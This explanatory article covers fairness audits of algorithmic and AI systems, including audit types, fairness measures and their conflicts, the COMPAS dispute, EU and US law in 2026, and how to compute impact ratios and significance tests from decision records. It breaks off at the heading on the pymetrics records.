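# Fairness audits of AI systems: methods, training of auditors and limits of bias detection in generated content

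## What a fairness audit is

A fairness audit is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats groups of people differently, together with a report to someone who can hold the system's owner to account. These are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex, age or disability. The systems audited include software that ranks job applicants or scores criminal defendants, and models that generate text and images. Company staff, consultants, journalists, academics and regulators all carry out audits, but they disagree about what counts as one.

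Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. The definition is broad enough to cover most fairness audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies and also examined how journalists, law firms, regulators and consultancies conduct audits. The auditors must be separate from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. The target must be a real product or a close substitute. For example, an audit of Proctorio, which sells exam-monitoring software, tested the open-source model underlying the product. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that a hiring tool needs scrutiny when it advances one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.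 The accountability requirement excludes the most work. Birhane and colleagues left out many academic papers on fairness because the work had no bearing, even an implied one, on what anyone would do about a particular system.

### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. BBQ, for example, scores a language model on questions about social groups where a stereotype suggests a wrong answer. The score describes the model under test conditions, and the product people use may behave differently. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that answers to BBQ changed depending on whether the questions went through a chat window or the API, which other programs use to call a model, and on whether the model could search the web. An auditor may use a benchmark, but then has to show that it resembles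 the use being audited and take the result to someone who can act on it.

An algorithmic impact assessment comes earlier than an audit, before the system goes into service. It is modelled on the environmental assessment done before a road or dam is built. The owner describes the system, its purpose, the people it may affect and what could go wrong. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private firms that score people for credit or insurance, to carry out an assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The assessment produces an open-ended list of risks. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that an audit has to end in a finding, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

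A compliance certificate states that a system met a set list of criteria. It can be the outcome of an audit, and Lam and colleagues, whose firm BABL AI audits hiring software, designed their own procedure to give that kind of assurance. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts certification as a type of audit. However, a certificate covers only its criteria. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of an employer whose algorithm favours one group and who then adjusts the scores by group until the results look balanced. An auditor who checks only the results will pass the system, although the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids that adjustment. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer case. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, by a method it credited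 to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action in several places over how it had gathered its photographs of faces.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

Fairness audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the system's owner. The owner's employees carry out first-party audits, paid contractors carry out second-party audits, and outsiders with no contract carry out third-party audits. Auditors who are more independent of the owner have less access to the system but more freedom to publish their findings.

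First-party auditors can inspect training data, code and unfinished versions of a model, and are well placed to get faults fixed before launch. The public seldom learns what they find. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, cites Amazon as an exception. The company made headlines in 2018 when it abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

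Second-party auditors may get similar access, but they almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, as Costanza-Chock explained in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* Pymetrics, which screens job candidates, hired researchers who examined its code, tested the system on deliberately biased data and published the full method and results. Other academics objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". HireVue, which also screens job candidates, engaged the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the contents.

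Third-party auditors work from public records or from a system's responses to their queries. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. Birhane and colleagues point out that third-party auditors have no legal protection as auditors, and that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods.

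Of the 152 people who answered the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 56 had taken part in an audit. Sixteen had worked as second-party auditors, 12 as first-party and 11 as third-party. Almost none of the auditors the researchers spoke to could share their methods or results, though almost all thought the law should require disclosure. The published record therefore leans towards the work of outsiders and is not a representative sample of audits.

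Papers on auditing classify auditors differently, so the same paid audit can be called second-party, third-party or internal. *Outsider Oversight* defines a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and places the work of journalists and academics outside the conventional meaning of the word. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent even when the audited company pays, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor with a contract as internal. A reader of an audit report learns more from finding out who chose and paid the auditor, and who decided what went into the published version, than from the label.

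### From fictitious job applicants to internal audits

The method began in the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, as Head and Metaxa recount in the university lecture *AI Auditing*. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development turned it into a formal research design, the audit study. Researchers later sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews as well. Live testers had drawbacks. Two actors always differ in more than race, they know what the study is for, and their wages keep the samples small.

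Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided these problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by using paper résumés. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They typically sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African American name and the other a distinctively White name. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American names about 15. A White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. Better credentials also increased callbacks less for African American names, so the gap widened as the résumés improved.

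Because names were assigned to résumés at random, only the names can explain the gap in callbacks. But employers may have been responding to social class as well as race, since a name like Lakisha may suggest both. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given it to their children, and found little relationship. The same uncertainty about class and race applies to every later test that uses names to signal race.

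By the 2010s software was making or shaping many of these decisions. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) described five designs for applying the audit study to online platforms in general. They noted that the housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of them important individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of one company, which can be expected to fight back.

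| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and code without its data reveals little |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what the platform showed them, or collects their results with consent | Memory is unreliable, and without random assignment the cause stays unclear |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries and records the answers | It often breaks the platform's terms of service, and again lacks random assignment |
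| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users who differ in a chosen trait | It feeds the platform false data, at some legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people to perform set tasks and hand over the results | Paying enough testers is expensive |

Sandvig and colleagues thought code audits were unlikely to work, because no company's code contains an explicit instruction to discriminate. The discrimination comes from the code and the data together, and appears only when someone runs them. They favoured crowdsourcing, partly for legal reasons. One of them had been advised that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US computer crime statute as it stood in 2014. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use and found that code audits were still scarce. Twenty-one of the 62 dealt mainly with discrimination.

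Outsiders tend to arrive after launch, when a system may already have hurt people. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), many of them at Google, therefore proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies audit their own systems during development, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Their framework has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and its likely effects on people.
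2. Mapping: they establish who built which part, interview those people and start a list of ways the system could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the records of the data and the model, and find out which are missing.
4. Testing: they try inputs designed to provoke the failures on the list, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's declared principles and draw up a plan with the engineers.

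Two hypothetical projects illustrate the framework. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and that the booth may not work for customers who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people. Retraining on more varied faces and making the automatic trigger optional could be enough. The other project is a tool that screens for child abuse. An error can separate a family or leave a child in danger, and the audit may lead the company to cancel the project.

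Raji and colleagues conceded that internal auditors share interests with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can become reputation management. *Outsider Oversight* later cited Google as an example of this conflict of interest, because the company had dismissed members of its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

### Two kinds of harm

A system does allocative harm when it denies a group jobs, loans, benefits or other goods. Amazon's hiring algorithm would have done this to women if the company had relied on it. A system does representational harm when its output demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Head and Metaxa give the example of TikTok's AI manga filter, which redraws users' photographs in the style of Japanese comics. The filter denied nobody a job or a loan, but users noticed sexualised pictures and racial and gender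 biases in the results. The two harms can coincide. An advertisement that hints at an arrest record demeans the person whose name it appears beside, and an employer who sees it when searching for that name may turn the person down.

Allocative harm is usually easier to audit because decisions leave records. ProPublica could compare each defendant's score with what the defendant later did, and count the mistakes by race. Generated content seldom allows this. A request for a picture of a nurse has no correct answer to check the picture against, and no fixed outcome such as hired or rejected. The auditor has to decide which features of the picture matter (the nurse's apparent sex, skin colour, clothing, posture) and find a reliable way to label them. There is also no record of who was affected. The system's owner may know who requested the picture but not who saw it afterwards, and the people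 it stereotypes may not be users at all. An auditor of generated content therefore has to set a standard before measuring anything, and an owner who dislikes the result can dispute that standard.

### The course of an audit

The auditor first defines the scope of the audit: the system, the groups, the harm in question and the expectation the system should meet. The auditor also picks a fairness measure, a formula that expresses a difference in treatment as a number, and applies it to records of past decisions, test inputs or a sample of generated output. The auditor then judges whether a disparity is larger than chance would produce, what causes it and whether it is big enough to matter. Raji, Smart and colleagues could offer no threshold for how big is big enough. They observed that engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough, and that safety engineering has agreed on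 such limits while AI ethics has not.

The system's owner is responsible for correcting any problems and may retrain the model, remove an input or change the product around it. A retest repeats the original measurement on the changed system, because a change that helps one group can hurt another. The report goes to people who can act on it, such as managers, a regulator or the public.

Auditors with a contract can follow this order to the end. The firm Holistic AI, for example, puts mitigation before the final sign-off in its four-stage scheme. Third-party auditors cannot alter the system, so the stages that Birhane and colleagues describe run from finding the harm and naming the standard to measurement and advocacy, and do not include correction. These auditors have to report first and can retest later only if the owner acts on the report and the system is still open to queries. By then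 the system may have changed for other reasons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* warns that AI providers update their products between versions without telling the public. An audit report therefore needs to give the dates of its tests as well as the name of the system.

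## Choosing the question, the fairness measure and the access

Before measuring anything, an auditor must choose which decision or output to examine, which groups to compare, which fairness measure to use, and how much access to the system they need. These choices constrain one another because some measures require records that an outsider cannot get. Asking whether a hiring tool is fair leaves all of these choices open, so the auditor needs a more specific question, such as whether the tool advanced women at a lower rate than men among people who applied for warehouse jobs between January and June.

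### The decision, the groups and the comparison

Software seldom makes a decision alone. A tool may rank 500 applicants, a recruiter may read the top 50, and a manager may hire three of them. An audit that looks only at the three hires mixes the tool's effect with the recruiter's and the manager's. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, offers a workable test of which outputs matter. Under the law, a tool "materially influences" a decision when its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people.

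Choosing an audit question is harder for general-purpose models. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same models in very different ways. A single bias figure for the whole model may not describe either use, so the audit question has to specify one.

Auditors can take their first list of groups to compare from discrimination law. US employment law protects majorities as well as minorities, so an audit should also report results for men and white applicants. It should look at combinations of traits too, such as sex and race together. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women both advance at 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who checks sex and race separately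 will miss that Black women do much worse than Black men.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones. The US Supreme Court held that this contrast could not establish discrimination because it did not show who had been qualified and available for the better jobs. For a hiring tool, the natural comparison is among the people it scored, but this still leaves out anyone the advertisement's wording or placement discouraged from applying.

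### Three fairness measures

Most audits of decisions use one of three fairness measures. All three apply to a system that flags some people, for example as likely to commit fraud. A "true case" is a person who has the property the system is meant to detect.

- **Equal selection rates.** The system flags the same share of each group. The auditor needs to know only whom the system flagged and which group they belong to. The measure ignores accuracy, so a system could pass by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.
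- **Equal error rates.** The system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false-positive rate is the share of people who are not true cases whom the system flags anyway. The false-negative rate is the share of true cases it misses, and the remainder is the detection rate.
- **Equal predictive value.** Of the people the system flags, the same share are true cases in each group. Calibration extends the idea to a whole scale of scores: people with a score of 7 turn out to be true cases equally often, whatever their group.

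The last two measures require data on later outcomes, which is often missing. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, so it can calculate the predictive value of an approval. But it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate its error rates without making assumptions about those applicants. Employers have the same problem with rejected applicants, which is one reason audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates.

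### Why the measures conflict

When groups differ in their share of true cases, no system can satisfy all three measures at once. For example, in two groups of 1,000 people each, group A has 500 true cases and group B has 200. A system detects 80% of the true cases in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
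| Other people | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A person in group A who is not a true case is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group B. Nothing in the system favours group B. The gap follows from an identity that holds for any group:

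false-positive rate = detection rate × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (true cases ÷ other people)

The first two terms are the same in both groups, at 80% and one quarter (one wrong flag for every four correct ones). The last term is 1 in group A and one quarter in group B, so group A's false-positive rate must be four times group B's.

Equalising the false-positive rates shifts the gap to predictive value. Suppose the owner loosens the system for group B until it wrongly flags 20% of the people who are not true cases, as it does in group A, while still detecting 80% of true cases. It now flags 160 true cases and 160 other people in group B, so predictive value there falls to 50%. Equalising selection rates can force the system to miss true cases. If it flags 200 people in each group, it must miss at least 300 of the 500 true cases in group A, even if every flag there is correct.

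The conflict disappears if the groups have the same share of true cases. Perfect accuracy removes only part of it, because a system that made no mistakes would have equal error rates and equal predictive value but would still flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Auditors can rarely assume equal shares or perfect accuracy.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict is COMPAS, the Northpointe reoffending score that ProPublica audited in 2016. ProPublica compared error rates and found that, in its records from Broward County, Florida, 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the score satisfied a different standard, calibration, because a given score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. Vadlamani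 and colleagues use an auditing tool called AVOIR to check the two claims and find support for both.

Both could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data, just as true cases are more common in group A above. The false-positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants no greater risk of a damaging label than anyone else in that position. A judge needs calibration, so that a score means the same thing for every defendant. If a 7 meant a different risk for Black and white defendants, it would mislead the judge.

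Both sides also used arrest records to determine who had reoffended. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. The choice of fairness measure does not correct this error, which comes from counting arrests as reoffending.

Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that without a clear specification, auditors can reach opposite findings from the same data. The auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results, and give the reason. The harm done by each kind of mistake is a sensible guide to that choice. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail, which is a reason to compare false-positive rates. In screening for a treatable disease, a missed case is usually the worse mistake. Publishing the other measures as well makes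 it harder for an owner to advertise only the one its system satisfies.

### What each level of access can reveal

An auditor can work with four levels of access, but a higher level does not always include the lower ones. For example, a journalist may obtain decision records without being able to query the system.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the output changes when a test input changes only in a signal of the person's group | How the system treats its real users, and why the output changes |
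| Decision records | Selection rates by group and, where later outcomes exist, error rates and predictive value | Which input causes a gap, and what would have happened to people the system turned down |
| Model and training data | Which inputs drive a gap, who is missing from the data, and whether another version would be as accurate with a smaller gap | What staff do with the output |
| Deployed workflow | Whether staff follow, ignore or override the output, and whether they do so equally for all groups | The causes of a gap inside the model, unless the auditor has access to that as well |

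Insiders usually get more access than outsiders. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making companies more secretive. Some developers, including those of Qwen and DeepSeek, release parts of their systems for anyone to test, but a product built on such a model may behave differently from the model.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* argues that querying a system is not enough for effective oversight, and that the EU's AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no further access. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law, but not journalists or academics, go through the authority that supervises the market to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act.

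An auditor may also need access to the workflow to determine whether a law applies. California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. To check this, the auditor has to see how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the tool, because sending queries to the tool doesn't show how reviewers use its output.

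Decision records are of little use for an audit unless they show each person's group, and owners often do not hold that information. In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on sex or age. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets developers and users of AI systems process the restricted data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. That condition could prevent owners from sending the data to an outside auditor, who might instead have to write the tests for the owner's staff to run.

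### What the law required in December 2026

#### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Developers of these systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a threshold.

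Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The EU said the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The impact assessments required by Article 27 are also postponed to those dates. A system already on the market before its date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool for years without these duties ever applying to it.

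#### US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, supports two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, the employer treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. In a disparate-impact claim, a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court accepted the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The claim has three steps:

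1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The federal government has stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, then dropped the theory. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths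 rule. On the office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores do.

The opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

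Separate federal rules cover political bias. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and in December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Auditing for ideological neutrality means comparing a model's answers on contested political questions, not its treatment of groups. The two kinds of audit can favor opposite changes to a model. The order names the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as a concern, so a developer who instructs a model to vary the race of the people it describes might reduce stereotyping and, by doing so, put a federal contract at risk.

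#### The states

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May the state enacted a narrower law without the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

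The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless the xAI case delays it. It covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. Companies must tell people that they use an automated tool, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. They must also keep records for three years. These may include version numbers and change logs, which would help an auditor establish which version of a tool made a decision. Enforcement may be gentle at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

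California's privacy rules also take effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses must give notice before using a covered tool and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess how well a job applicant would perform, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relies on the exception will want evidence that the tool meets both conditions. California's employment-discrimination rules have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Under those rules, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, is relevant to a claim.

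Illinois comes closest to an explicit outcome standard. Since 1 January 2026, its civil rights law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim.

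None of these four states requires a fairness audit, unlike New York City, whose Local Law 144 requires one for hiring tools. In most of them, the incentive to audit is that an employer may later have to defend a lawsuit.

### Unequal outcomes or unequal treatment

The retreat in federal law reflects an old disagreement about what discrimination is. People who judge discrimination by its outcomes hold that a needless barrier wrongs those it excludes, whatever its author intended. *Griggs* is their central case. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices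 and not simply at motives. It held that good intentions do not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for one group. The argument is especially strong for software, which has no motives and can reproduce an old pattern of exclusion that nobody at the company chose.

People who judge fairness only by treatment hold that the law protects individuals from being treated differently because of their race or sex, but does not guarantee equal results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal outcomes (disparate impact) pushes employers towards quotas. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white candidates did better, then threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held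 that this discriminated against the candidates who had earned promotion. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

The two camps are closer on some points than they may appear. Under *Griggs*, employers could defend a practice that produced disparities if it was related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that unequal results can be evidence of a discriminatory motive. Much of the practical dispute is over how good the employer's justification must be. Few hiring tools will fail if any rational purpose is enough, but many may have trouble if employers have to show that the tool predicts performance, because few employers have the data.

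An audit of treatment and an audit of outcomes can reach different conclusions about the same tool. A hypothetical hiring tool deducts points for a long commute, on the theory that distant workers quit sooner. It advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 150 of 1,000 Black applicants, many of whom live further away. An auditor checking only treatment submits pairs of identical résumés under different names. The scores match because the tool ignores names and applies the commute rule to everyone, so the tool passes. An auditor checking outcomes sees from the decision records that Black applicants advance at half the white rate, and asks whether commuting distance predicts who quits and whether the tool would work as well without it. This second audit needs applicants' race, data on past employees and access to the model, while the first needs only the ability to submit résumés.

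The outcome audit is still useful to an employer who accepts the federal view. Under that view, a plaintiff must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity and an equally effective alternative, and an audit that tests each rule separately would find both if they exist. Acting on the findings carries legal risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who drops the commute rule can defend the decision better with evidence that the rule failed to predict who quits than with the selection rates alone.

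## Measuring disparities in records of decisions

The outcome audit of the commuting rule started from a gap between two selection rates in the employer's records. The arithmetic for measuring such a gap is simple, but it is harder to choose which decisions to count together and how to handle applicants whose group nobody recorded.

### Assembling the records

The auditor needs one row per application, showing the position, the date, the applicant's group, the tool's score or recommendation, and the version of the tool that produced it. The auditor also needs to remove test runs, duplicates and applications the tool never scored. An anonymous identifier for each applicant lets the auditor follow people who apply more than once.

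The auditor then defines selection, which in an audit of the tool should mean the tool's recommendation, not the final hire. A tool that produces scores needs a cut-off, and the gap between groups can change with the cut-off. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the audit that pymetrics paid for, describes a typical arrangement in which candidates below the 50th percentile are "Not Recommended", those from the 50th to the 70th are "Recommended", and the rest are "Highly Recommended". The auditor should test every cut-off that the employer uses. New York City's rules for scoring tools instead require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

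It also helps to check which outcome is better for the person being assessed. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had to set aside two HackerRank tools, one of which detects plagiarism, because applicants were better off if these tools did not select them.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

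Under the federal regulation behind the rule, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the regulation allows evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere.

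The regulation may not last much longer. After the Office of Legal Counsel declared it unconstitutional in June 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to it from the government's own personnel regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the regulation's interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It had not issued a final rule when National Law Review described the plan. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact anyway.

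An impact ratio can mislead when one group is very small. If four of the five applicants from a small group succeed, their 80% selection rate can become the standard for every other group. New York's rules let auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the audit then doesn't show how the tool treats those groups. The ratio also depends on whether auditors count successes or failures. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the second group fails five times as often. A report should therefore give the selection rates and the number of applicants next to every ratio.

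### Allowing for chance

Two groups will rarely have identical selection rates, even if the tool treats them alike. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between the rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group being examined, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined.

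Suppose that for job A a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from group X and 60 of 100 from group Y. The gap is 0.30, and p is 90 ÷ 200, or 0.45. The formula's denominator is √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02), or about 0.07, so z is about 4.3, above the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a z of at least 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20, and a z of at least 4.3 far less than one time in a thousand.

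Adverse impact, as auditors usually define it, requires both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Each condition covers a weakness in the other:

| Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.3 | No: chance could easily explain the gap |
| 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 4,800 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No: the gap is probably real but small |

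Ten applicants per group are too few to tell whether the tool treats the groups differently, so the "No" in the first row does not show that it is fair. The auditor should say so and look for more data. The z-test is also unreliable with samples this small, and Fisher's exact test is a better choice.

An auditor who tests many positions should also expect some false alarms, about five for every 100 fair positions at the 1.96 threshold. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor converts each z into a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool treated the groups alike) and lists the p-values from smallest to largest. With five positions, the smallest must be no more than 0.01, the next no more than 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that meets its limit and flags that position and all those before it.

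For example, with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the correction flags three positions instead of the four flagged without it. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the positions flagged. It does not remove a bias in the impact ratio. The best rate among several groups is often partly due to chance, so comparing every other group with it somewhat exaggerates the gaps.

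### How pooling positions hides a disparity

The same tool may screen applicants for many jobs, and an auditor who adds them together can miss large disparities. Suppose job B reverses the pattern of job A:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (group X) |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (group Y) |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

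Both groups have a rate of 45% in the pooled data, so the tool passes even though applicants from group X are at a disadvantage for job A.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in none of them. For example, a tool might select 60% of applicants from every group for an easy job and 20% for a competitive one. If group X has 80 applicants for the competitive job and 20 for the easy one, and group Y has the reverse, the tool selects 28 people from group X and 52 from group Y. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the tool selects both groups at the same rate in each job. This disparity comes from the groups applying for different jobs rather than from the tool's scoring, though the auditor may still want to ask why their applications differ.

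The federal guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job. Their allowance for small numbers gives some support to combining similar jobs that each have too few applicants to test, but not jobs that have enough. New York City lets auditors pool data from different positions and even different employers.

### The pymetrics records

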